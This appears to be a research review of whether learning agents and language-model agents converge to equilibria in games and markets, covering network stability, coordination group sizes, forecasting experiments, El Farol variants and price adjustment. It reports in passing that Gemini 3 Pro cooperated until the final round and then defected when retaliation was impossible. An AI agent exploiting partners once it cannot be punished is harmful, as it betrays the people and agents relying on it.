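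Kang's paper is about off-the-shelf agents, but under the successful rule the language model only picked a label, and a conventional planner chose the move. When the model chose actions itself and payoffs were known, it stayed off the cooperative path in every scored round. Since Kang built the other two rules on top of direct choice, the tests seem to leave out the most common case in practice, a model that reasons in its own way before it acts.

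Self-play by one small model therefore gives only narrow support to a claim about independently built agents in markets. Two copies of the same model share habits of interpretation, so the grain-of-truth condition is unusually easy to meet. Each copy also had only two or three actions, one opponent, fixed payoffs and a perfect record of past moves. Even so, when payoffs were hidden, about a quarter of rounds were still off the cooperative path after about 190 rounds of play. A more informative test would pair different models, give them no common target, and let each choose its own moves.

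## Does a larger number of participants make a system less stable?

Each of Kang's agents learned about a single opponent, but markets can have thousands of participants. Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about how this affects stability. In some models, learning settles less often as players join. In others, the number of players hardly matters, and economists have long treated large markets as the easy case. Much of the conflict comes from whether each model assumes that new players add to the forces acting on everyone else or dilute them.

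### Random games

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in typical games instead of hand-picked ones. They filled each payoff table with random numbers and kept it fixed while p players learned from repeated play. The parameter Γ sets how much the players' interests conflict. At Γ = −1, the payoffs in each outcome add up to zero; at Γ = 0, they are unrelated; and at the maximum, Γ = p − 1, every player gets the same payoff.

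Every player keeps a score for each action, based on what that action would have earned in past rounds, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. Old payoffs fade from the score at rate α, and β sets how sharply choices respond to scores. If players adjust in small steps, only the ratio T = α/β, the exploration rate, matters. When T is high, players forget quickly or respond weakly to scores, so they keep trying actions that look inferior.

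When interests conflict and T is high, play comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts. At low T, play usually becomes chaotic, and a player may use an action heavily for a long time and then almost abandon it. When interests align, there are several resting points at low T, and where play starts determines which one it reaches. In both cases, adding players raises the T needed for a single resting point.

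A calculation for Γ = 0 and a very large number of actions shows why. Let q measure how unevenly players spread their probability over their actions, with q = 1 when all actions are equally likely. The more uneven the other players' strategies are, the more a player's own actions differ in payoff: the variance is q^(p−1). A learner responds to these differences by becoming more uneven too. At a resting point the two effects must balance, which requires

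q = exp(q^(p−1)/T²).

With u = (p − 1) ln q, this becomes u·exp(−u) = (p − 1)/T². The left side is at most 1/e, so a resting point exists only if T is at least √(e(p − 1)). This minimum is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred.

When interests conflict, the unstable region also grows roughly with the square root of the number of players, so at any given T, learning fails to settle once there are enough of them. In two-player zero-sum games of this kind, play settles at any positive T, but Sanders and colleagues found chaos over a range of T with three or more players.

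The simulations were small, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a table of 100 billion payoffs. With five players, the simulations could include only four actions per player. The results for large games therefore come from the calculation, which broadly matched the simulations, most closely when there were many actions.

Random games also lack most of the structure of real markets. If a seller cuts a price by a penny, its rivals' profits change slightly, but in a random game any change of action replaces everyone's payoffs with unrelated numbers. Every player in a random game also affects every other. The model scales payoffs up as players join, so a player's choice matters as much against a hundred opponents acting at random as against one. That choice would matter less in a market where the effects of many small participants cancel out.

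### How many others each agent is tied to

Most agents deal directly with only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies agents on a network where each linked pair plays a two-player game, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those games. The agents use Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. In its small-step form, Q-learning follows the same equation as the rule above, with the same T.

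The result depends on how far linked agents' interests align. If A and B are the payoff tables of two linked agents, the alignment term σ is the largest value of ‖A + Bᵀ‖ over all links, where the bars denote a standard measure of a matrix's size. In matching pennies the two tables cancel and σ is 0. If two agents each earn 1 for choosing the same one of two options and 0 otherwise, σ is 2. Hussain and colleagues proved that learning converges to a single quantal response equilibrium if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

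T > ½ × σ × (the largest number of neighbours of any agent).

The total number of agents does not appear in the condition. Exploration works like a bonus for keeping one's options open, which pulls every agent back towards a mixture of actions. When the condition holds, this pull is stronger than any influence from the agent's neighbours, and the game with the bonus included is monotone, the property that made the two growers' outputs converge.

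If every link carries the same game, a tighter condition uses the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix instead of the number of neighbours. The table below applies both conditions to 50 agents. Its last column gives the most an agent with two actions could lose, relative to its best reply, by exploring at the rate in the third column.

| Network of 50 agents | T needed in general | T needed with the same game on every link | Largest loss from exploring |
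|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 24.5σ | 24.5σ | 6.8σ |
| One hub linked to the other 49 | 24.5σ | 3.5σ | 0.97σ |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 1σ | 1σ | 0.28σ |

A ring of 5,000 agents would need no more exploration than a ring of 50. In simulations, the lowest exploration rate at which play settled rose linearly with the number of agents when all were linked, but stayed constant in a ring. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to networks whose links form at random, replacing the exact number of neighbours with the expected number. They observed convergence with 200 agents in sparse networks, whereas Sanders and colleagues had found that learning could fail with five players at low exploration rates. A designer can sometimes choose how densely agents are linked, for instance by limiting how far the robots in a swarm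 can communicate.

These are sufficient conditions, so learning may settle at lower rates too. The network model assumes that every new link adds a full-sized game to an agent's payoff. If the payoff were the average over the agent's links, σ would shrink as the number of neighbours grew, and the requirement for 50 fully linked agents would fall from 24.5σ to 0.5 times the original σ. Neighbours are therefore destabilising when they add to an agent's total stakes, as extra trading partners might, but the condition gets no stricter if they only divide up a fixed amount of business.

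Pairwise zero-sum networks converge with any positive exploration rate, however many agents there are. The chaos in three-player zero-sum random games must therefore come from payoffs that depend on all three players' actions together and cannot be split into a separate payoff for each pair.

### What exploration costs

An agent that explores sometimes takes the worse action on purpose. If its two actions differ in payoff by g, it picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(g/T)) and loses g/(1 + exp(g/T)) on average. This average loss is small when g is tiny, because the payoffs are nearly equal, and when g is very large, because the agent rarely picks the worse action. The loss peaks at about 0.28T, when g is about 1.28T. Hussain and colleagues proved that, for any number of actions, the maximum loss grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

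The researchers also tried lowering exploration rates step by step, starting with the agent that had the most to gain by deviating, until play no longer settled. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this usually brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium. But the method requires someone who can observe all the agents and set their exploration rates, which no one in an open market can do.

This measure of loss can also miss most of what the agents lose. Suppose 50 agents, each linked to all the others, choose between two options, and each earns 1 for every other agent that makes the same choice. With enough exploration, the only equilibrium is for all of them to choose at random. No agent could gain by changing alone, so the measured loss is zero. Yet each earns 24.5 on average, and would earn 49 if they all agreed. When agents need to coordinate, exploration can therefore produce a unique,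 stable equilibrium by preventing them from coordinating.

### Large games with a reachable equilibrium

Sanders and colleagues' calculation covers games with far more actions than players. Equilibrium is much easier to reach in random games with many players and few actions. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) treats every combination of actions as a point on a map, with an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching to a best response. A pure Nash equilibrium is a point that no arrow leaves. In all but a small fraction of the games that have no ties and at least one pure equilibrium, a path of arrows leads from every non-equilibrium point to every pure equilibrium. The fraction of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added.

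A simple rule is then enough. In each round, every player stays put with some fixed probability and otherwise switches to the best response to the last round's actions. Because chance sometimes lets players move one at a time, in any order, play eventually follows a path to an equilibrium and stops there. Hart and Mas-Colell had shown that no rule this simple succeeds in every game that has a pure equilibrium. Their counterexample contains a loop of points at which only one player ever wants to move, so play cannot escape. Extra players add ways out of a loop. With two actions each, the chance that exactly one of n players wants to move from a randomly chosen point is n/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 with four players but about 1 in 52,000 with 20.

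The theorem does not limit how long play takes to reach a pure equilibrium. Fifty players with two actions each have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and on average only one of them is a pure equilibrium. A program that tried a million combinations a second would need 36 years to try them all. Play might get there much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it. About 37 per cent of large random games have no pure equilibrium. The theorem also requires the number of actions to be small compared with the square root of the number of players. A pricing algorithm that can charge any of a thousand prices would need more than a million competitors to meet that requirement.

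### Why economists expect large markets to be easier

Economists are optimistic about large markets because they assume that no participant is big enough to move the price and that independent errors cancel out. Both assumptions hold better as the market grows. A buyer who takes the price as given can ignore what any particular rival is thinking, and the typical error in an average of independent guesses shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses.

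But participants who are each negligible can still all move at once. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) sets out the standard example, in which a continuous mass of drivers chooses between two roads and the delay on each is proportional to its traffic. The drivers learn by multiplicative weights. Let s be the share of drivers on the first road in equilibrium, and a the total traffic multiplied by the intensity of learning. Close to equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − a·s(1 − s). Once a exceeds 2/(s(1 − s)), that factor falls below −1, so drivers overshoot the equilibrium by more each round.

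For two identical roads, the limit on a is 8. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers start on the first road. With a = 4, that road's share is within 0.2 percentage points of one half after a single round. With a = 10, the share goes from 60 per cent to 36, 70, 24 and 81, and eventually alternates between about 86 and 14. The share still averages one half over time, as in equilibrium, but the average driver's delay is 50 per cent longer because in each round most drivers are on the same road.

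According to *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), this waste reaches its worst possible level as traffic grows, with nearly everybody switching from one road to the other and back. If the equilibrium split is uneven, enough traffic produces chaos. *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) proves that chaos can also arise without multiplicative weights or congestion, when a continuous population chooses between two actions by comparing payoffs or imitating others and enough members revise their choices each round. The games in that paper are potential games, which are among the most stable when players adjust in small steps.

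In the road example, the roads stay the same size as traffic grows, so twice as many drivers cause twice the delay. If capacity grew with traffic, *a* would not rise and extra drivers would do no harm. The optimistic view therefore holds only if a market's capacity grows with its membership, or if participants adjust gently or at different times. Software that reacts to a shared data feed on a fixed schedule may not adjust gently or at different times.

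Even independent errors cancel only if participants respond to them roughly in proportion. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested this with a simulated economy. Itkin fitted simple equations to the decisions that the language model DeepSeek made for households, then had each simulated household misread an economic signal in its own way. The misreadings largely cancelled in decisions about how much to consume, and by Itkin's formula they would keep cancelling up to about 25,000 households. In decisions about whether to work, the error was the same with 3,200 households as with 100. Adding households cannot remove this error because misreadings in opposite directions have unequal effects. A household that is already almost certain to work cannot become much more likely to work by misreading the signal upwards, but it may stop working if it misreads the signal downwards.

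### How large a group of language models can agree?

Language-model agents respond to a crowd differently from learning algorithms because they read about it in a prompt. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave groups of identical agents a choice between two meaningless labels, with half the group starting on each. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others and their current choices, then chose again. The prompt did not tell it to agree with them.

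Let m be the share of the group on the first label minus the share on the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first label closely followed

P(m) = (tanh(bm) + 1)/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve and b measures the pull of the majority. At b = 0 agents choose at random, and at very high b they always follow the majority.

If choosing the first label counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, an agent's expected choice is P(m) − (1 − P(m)) = tanh(bm). The group's m therefore drifts towards tanh(bm). For a small majority, tanh(bm) is almost equal to bm, so if b is below 1, an agent's choice is less one-sided on average than the group it sees, and the majority disappears. At b = 0.8, a majority of m = 0.2 produces new choices that average 0.16. At b = 1.5, the same majority produces an average of 0.29, so it grows until m = tanh(1.5m),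 at about 0.86.

At that point about 7 per cent of agents still use the other label. Unanimity requires a stronger pull. In a group that already agrees, each agent dissents with a probability of roughly exp(−2b), so the expected number of dissenters among N agents is N·exp(−2b). This drops below 1 when b exceeds ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that level, the group becomes unanimous only by a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group.

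The agents in the matching game above obey the same equation, with b = d/(2T) for an agent that has d neighbours and explores at rate T. If T is high enough to guarantee a single equilibrium, b is therefore below 1 and no majority can last. Hussain and colleagues would call a population stable in a case where De Marzo and colleagues would say it had failed to coordinate.

For most models, b fell as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues defined the critical group size as the size at which b drops to ½ ln N. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. They compared these figures with the limit of about 200 often given for informal human groups. They also found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to have larger critical sizes.

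Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Itkin's later tests suggest that b falls in larger groups because some models misread long lists. The limit depends on that fall, since the equation doesn't make majorities harder to sustain in larger groups if b stays the same. Models recognised a three-to-one majority perfectly at every list length Itkin tried, but some missed narrow majorities in long lists. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the count for each label, its b stopped falling and the limit disappeared. The added sentence made the prompt slightly longer, but GPT-4o also held steady when Itkin asked only which label was more common.

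| Model | Largest group that readily becomes unanimous (De Marzo and colleagues) | Largest group that sustains a majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 30 (version 3) | about 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | no limit found |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit found |

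The two columns use different standards. Itkin placed the limit where b falls to 1, while De Marzo and colleagues applied a stricter test, unanimity. DeepSeek's b stayed near 1.9 at every size, which is enough to sustain a majority of about 97 per cent indefinitely but produces unanimity only in groups of up to about 45. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted without error, so their choices followed even the narrowest majority. The length of the list no longer limits agreement among models like these, and a platform that displays totals would remove the limit for weaker models too.

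### Which option a large group chooses

Whether a group can agree is separate from what it agrees on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that never see the whole group. The agents meet in pairs, and each picks one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they do not, and each remembers only its last five encounters. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far larger than they could have run directly.

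Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest population shown to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent in the largest. Almost every combination of model and word pair had a size beyond which all runs that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size was two agents for one pair in Llama 3.1 and about 10,000 for one pair in Qwen's QwQ-32B.

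Populations did not always settle on the word that agents preferred at the start. With no history, Llama leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". In other cases, interaction strengthened an initial preference or created one where the model had been neutral. Models that barely differed alone could also settle on different words in groups. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

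Flint and colleagues explain this by the smaller role of chance in large groups. In a small population, a few lucky matches early on can fill most agents' memories with one word, so the result tends to reflect agents' first choices. In a large population, these chance effects cancel out, and the outcome depends on how agents respond to mixed histories, which may favour a different word. Either word could become the convention, but often only one is stable, or the usual starting point leads to only one. Population size therefore affects which equilibrium the population reaches, and a developer who tests one agent, or a group of five, could get the wrong answer about a population of thousands.

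Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", reached agreement less often as their numbers grew, and large populations did not agree at all. For "less" and "more", the equations show that agreement on either word is unstable, so a large population keeps using both.

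## Do language-model agents form the expectations that equilibrium requires?

The agents in the word game could reach a convention by reacting to their last few partners. In most economic settings, participants also have to predict what others will do, and in equilibrium those predictions come true. Kang's convergence proof covers only agents whose predictions of each other improve with play. Recent experiments have tested how well language models predict others' behavior, either by asking agents for forecasts or by putting them in games where bad forecasts lower their payoffs.

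### Fifty agents forecast a turnout

Liu and colleagues enlarged the attendance game to 50 GPT-5 agents, whose own values for attending were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 49. An attendee receives its own value plus b for each person in the room, minus the price p. If n agents attend in equilibrium, they are the n with the highest values, so the least keen of them has a value of 50 − n. That agent just breaks even, which gives

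n = (50 − p)/(1 − b).

The researchers tried a weak network effect (b = 0.25) and a strong one (b = 0.75). For each, they chose six prices at which 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 agents should attend. The prices ran from 12.49 to 49.99 under the weak effect and from 37.49 to 49.99 under the strong one. The second range is narrower because raising the price by 1 lowers attendance by 4 agents under the strong effect, instead of 1.3.

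In theory, this equilibrium is easy to find. Each price has only one, so agents do not have to guess which of several the others expect. It is also stable. If everyone's forecast is 20 people away from equilibrium, turnout will be only 20b away, which is 5 under the weak effect and 15 under the strong one. At a fixed price, agents that expected the last turnout to repeat would therefore get closer to equilibrium every round.

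In the one-off version, agents saw a price but no past rounds. Their average forecast was too close to the middle, too low at low prices and too high at high prices. Individual forecasts also varied widely, although in equilibrium all 50 agents would make the same one. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, was 6.7 people under the weak effect and 14.0 under the strong one. Always guessing 25 would give an error of 17.1, so GPT-5 did only a little better than that under the strong effect.

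In the repeated version, each run had six rounds, each with a different price. Prices rose steadily, fell steadily, or swung between high and low, with the swings shrinking or growing. The researchers also varied how many past rounds an agent could see.

| Path of prices | Weak effect, last round only | Weak effect, longest history | Strong effect, last round only | Strong effect, longest history |
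|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Shrinking swings | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Growing swings | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

*Root-mean-square error of agents' forecasts, in people.*

When prices moved steadily, a long history made the agents' forecasts much more accurate and brought them closer together. Remembering a single round led to larger errors than remembering none, except when prices rose. When price swings shrank over time, even agents with the longest history were about as wrong as those with none.

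In the textbook account, the order of past prices should not matter, because the equilibrium at today's price depends only on that price, the agents' values and b. But it does matter to an agent that starts its forecast from the last turnout. Suppose turnout is always at equilibrium. On a steady path, an agent that expects the last turnout to repeat is wrong by 10 people each time. With shrinking swings, turnout goes 0, 50, 10, 40, 20, 30, and the same agent is wrong by 50, then 40, 30, 20 and 10. GPT-5 agents forecast much more accurately than this, so they did respond to the price, but probably not enough. When prices fell, their average forecast stayed too low even with a long history, as it would if they gave too much weight to the smaller turnouts of earlier rounds. That habit should also have made their forecasts too high when prices rose, but the average then was close to equilibrium,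 so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues conclude that equilibrium reasoning does not arise by itself in these agents, and that they forecast from history because language models predict from preceding text. The experiment supports a narrower claim. Liu and colleagues do not report whether agents knew how the others' values were distributed. Without that knowledge, agents could not have calculated the equilibrium, and it would have been reasonable to rely on past turnout. Agents with high values tended to expect larger crowds, which suggests that they based their estimates of others' values partly on their own. The price also changed every round, so no group could learn what happens when it stays constant. The paper also gives the longest history in the agents' memory as six rounds in one passage and thirteen in another.

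### A bar that punishes shared expectations

Unlike the attendance game, the El Farol bar problem rewards agents for making different forecasts. People decide separately each week whether to go to a bar, and they enjoy the evening only if fewer than, say, 60 per cent of them go. Moro points out in *The Minority Game* that expectations have to differ: if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes, and everyone is wrong. Past attendance does not reveal which forecasting rules the others are using, so nobody can deduce the right choice. In simulations with simple forecasting programs, attendance fluctuates around the threshold and never settles.

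In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside could tell. Agents could move one square at a time and send messages to others nearby. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance climbed to 12 and then tended to hover slightly above it.

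Crowding drove some agents out of the bar. Agents inside chose to stay where they were 76.5 per cent of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4 per cent when it was crowded. Those that had been inside longest were the least likely to leave. Groups formed before the bar filled up, and in one run an agent repeatedly stepped outside to make room for others. Takata and colleagues compare this behaviour to people settling for an outcome that is good enough. But the prompt set no goal and the agents earned no payoffs, so the study can't show whether they missed an equilibrium.

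Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, did use payoffs. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent that requested a unit gained 1 if demand stayed within capacity and lost 1 otherwise. An agent that held back gained 1 if demand exceeded capacity and lost 1 otherwise. Agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and saw how many agents had requested a unit over the last five to ten rounds.

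With four agents and two places, the system overloaded in 53.8 per cent of rounds with smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) and in 72.5 per cent with larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Mori and Johnson compared these figures with a baseline of 31.25 per cent, the overload rate if each agent requested a place at random with probability 2/4, so that average demand equalled capacity.

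That benchmark makes sense for the operator of a power grid, but the agents had no reason to aim for it. If the other three agents each request half the time, requesting wins when at most one of them requests, which happens half the time. Holding back wins only when all three request, which happens one time in eight. Every agent would therefore want to request more often. The two options are equally good when each agent requests with a probability p of about 0.65, which solves p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0. At that equilibrium, the system overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to this figure, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it. Well-informed players facing these payoffs would therefore also produce much of the overload that Mori and Johnson attribute to the agents' reasoning.

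The gap between larger and smaller models is also uncertain because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs differed in the agents' personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. The prompts had a large effect. With three agents and one place, in the equilibrium where all behave alike, each agent chooses between the two options with equal probability, and the system is overloaded half the time. The overload rate was 25 per cent for agents told that they were cautious, 70 per cent for those told they were contrarians, 81 per cent for believers in trends and 89 per cent for optimists.

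The researchers sorted the 154 agents from all the runs into three groups by their behaviour:

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds in which they requested | Average longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opportunistic" | 48.1% | 84.5% | 35 rounds |
| "Aggressive" | 27.3% | 58.6% | 11 rounds |
| "Conservative" | 24.7% | 20.0% | 74 rounds |

Mori and Johnson call these groups of agents with similar habits tribes, although the agents could not communicate and did not know who the others were. The habits closely followed the prompts, with 73 per cent of optimists ending up in the first group and 58 per cent of cautious agents in the third. Still, no group behaved like an agent that requests at a steady, well-judged rate and is served regularly.

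In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran the same kind of contest among seven agents built on six very small models, and found that the effect of sophistication depends on scarcity. When capacity was below about half the population, independent random requests caused the fewest overloads. Above that point, a mixture of different models that adjusted through experience did best. The language models only predicted the next number in a list of past attendances, and ordinary code turned that prediction into a decision.

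### Good bets and sudden jumps

Agents may form correct expectations about the world much more easily than about each other. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, published the predictions and pass marks before testing both abilities in Claude Opus 4.8.

The first part was a betting market. Three coin tosses determined a hidden state, and each agent saw a clue about it, such as the result of one toss. Each agent then spread its bets over the eight possible states, and those who had bet on the true state split the pool. Suppose one bettor knows how a coin landed and bets everything on that side, while another doesn't know and bets half on each side. The average bet on the winning side is 0.75, so the first bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1/0.75 = 1.33 and the second's by 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. The first pulls ahead by a factor of 2, whose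 natural logarithm, 0.69, is also the information in one coin toss, in nats. In general, the difference in two bettors' logarithmic growth should equal the difference in their information.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaps in growth equal gaps in information | Held: largest discrepancy 0.046 nats, against a limit of 0.05 |
| Extra members with independent clues add less and less to a group | Held |
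| Two clues that are useless apart but decisive together are worth more combined | Held: worth 0.62 nats out of a possible 0.69 |
| No group's wealth grows faster than the uncertainty about the state allows | Held |
| Over 40 rounds of betting, better-informed agents end up richer | Held: correct order in 4 of 5 runs |
| Agents with identical clues end up equally rich | Failed: equal in 2 of 4 usable runs |
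| A population responds smoothly to incentives | No verdict |

The first of these predictions is a mathematical identity for any agent that calculates its probabilities correctly. Its success shows that Opus could work out what a clearly described clue implied, which required no view of the other bettors. The failed prediction concerned what happens between agents over time. Agents with the same clue often staked everything on one state. If their bets differed in a single round, one could lose all its wealth and never recover, so a chance difference between identical agents became permanent.

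In the second part, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. A reward rose with position to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents received a separate bonus γ only at position 0, which represented the behaviour a supervisor wants. They also earned a little for sharing a position with their neighbours. The theory being tested predicted that the population's average distance from position 0 would vary smoothly, in proportion to g/γ, provided agents stayed spread out.

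The agents did not stay spread out in any of the 72 runs. The variance of their positions never exceeded 4.85 and was close to zero in most runs, whereas the theory required at least 5.31 and random scatter would give 21.25. Wherever γ was larger than 12g, all 20 agents sat at position 0 in every measured round. Where 12g was larger, they nearly always gathered at or near position 12. When the two rewards were close, the outcome could depend on chance. With γ = 6 and 12g = 8.4, seven runs ended near position 12 and one ended almost exactly at position 0.

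Qian describes such a population as drawn to one of a few attractors, and argues that an intervention either moves it from one to another or does nothing. In an exploratory test, raising γ from 6 to 6.5 did not bring the agents to position 0, while lowering g from 0.7 to 0.2 moved all of them there in all eight runs. These results fit Qian's description, although the comparison is uneven because γ changed by only 8 per cent and g by 71 per cent. The first change left 12g at 8.4, still above γ, and the second cut it to 2.4, below γ.

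The jump is consistent with equilibrium reasoning, since an agent that always takes the better-paid position will also switch abruptly when one reward overtakes the other. In the quantal response model, a smooth response to incentives comes from agents that often make mistakes, and Opus made very few. Qian's two earlier attempts with a much smaller model also failed to produce the smooth response, and in one of them the agents remained scattered as though they could not read the payoffs. The run that ended at the lower-paid position is harder to explain by individual payoffs alone. The reward for company probably made a chance early cluster permanent, much as a single expected guest could fill the room in the six-person game.

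On this evidence, a supervisor who gradually raises a penalty might see no change for a long time and then a complete change. The evidence comes from one model, in groups of 20 that played for 18 rounds.

### Prompts, older models and newer ones

These results may depend on the wording of prompts or on models that developers have since replaced. Wording clearly had a large effect in Mori and Johnson's runs. Liu and colleagues' findings seem more robust, because a second model, Qwen3-Plus, made one-off forecasts that erred in the same directions, and halving the setting that controls randomness in GPT-5's answers made little difference.

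*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough check of whether wording affects the results. It tested GPT-4, two of its predecessors, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, two players who chose the same option earned 10 for the one who preferred it and 7 for the other, and they earned nothing if they chose differently. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a program that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 a round, when following the pattern would have earned it 8.5. It still did not alternate when the researchers reordered and relabelled the options, switched between points, dollars and coins, changed the cover story and varied the payoffs.

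When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards, but it did not use these predictions when choosing its own moves. It coordinated better, including with human partners, when they had it state a prediction before each choice. Equilibrium requires participants both to expect the right thing and to act on it, and GPT-4 failed to do the second. This small change to the prompt partly fixed the problem, so the failure depended on how the model was used as well as on the model itself.

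Later models coordinate better, so the older failures to coordinate are a poor guide to current models. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in the same game Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the final rounds, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games, with full records of past rounds and randomised labels. The models' coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85. Qian's Opus agents, which could see their neighbours' positions, nearly always gathered in one place.

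Games that reward being different are harder for these agents, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents chose between two sides, and those on the smaller side won. At most five of the 11 can win, or 45 per cent, and each agent would have a 38 per cent chance if they all tossed coins. Agents won 37 per cent of the time when all 11 were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 30 per cent when all were the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single Pro agent did slightly better than the ten Flash-Lite agents it played with, but when six of the 11 were Pro, those six did clearly worse than the other five. Each mixture was run only one to three times, but the results point in the same direction as Mori and Johnson's comparison, and both models came from one family and worked from the same prompt.

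Newer models also differ widely in how much cooperation others should expect from them. In Affonso's tests, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

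These habits change between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size or reasoning ability did. An agent that has learned from long experience what to expect of its trading partners could therefore forecast their behaviour badly once one of them switches to a new model, even if every payoff in the market stays the same.

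## Do prices adjust to supply and demand when AI agents set them?

In principle, a market spares its participants much of this forecasting. A shopper who sees the price of bread doesn't need to predict what other shoppers will do, because the price already reflects how much they want and how much bakers can supply. This works only if prices move to levels at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Those prices, together with the trades people choose when they take them as given, form a competitive equilibrium.

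Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a competitive equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. Like Nash's theorem, their proof does not describe how anyone would reach an equilibrium.

### Prices that follow excess demand

The standard account of adjustment uses excess demand, which is the amount of a good that people want minus the amount available. The price rises when excess demand is positive and falls when it is negative:

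dpᵢ/dt = fᵢ(p),

where pᵢ is the price of good i and fᵢ(p) is the excess demand for it at current prices. Nobody trades until prices stop moving.

This process reaches equilibrium if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one raises demand for every other, as when a higher coffee price raises demand for tea. The good whose price is furthest above its equilibrium level, in percentage terms, is in excess supply, so its price falls. If every price were too high by that percentage, supply would still equal demand, because only relative prices matter. But the other goods are cheaper than they would be in that case, so people switch to them. By the same reasoning, the price of the most underpriced good rises, so both deviations from equilibrium shrink.

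Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, gave the first examples in which the process fails. In the simplest, three people each own one unit of a different good. Person 1 owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Person 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and person 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. In equilibrium all three prices are equal. Suppose they start at 2, 1 and 1:

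| | Income | Wants of good 1 | Wants of good 2 | Wants of good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total (supply is 1) | | 1 | 7/6 | 5/6 |

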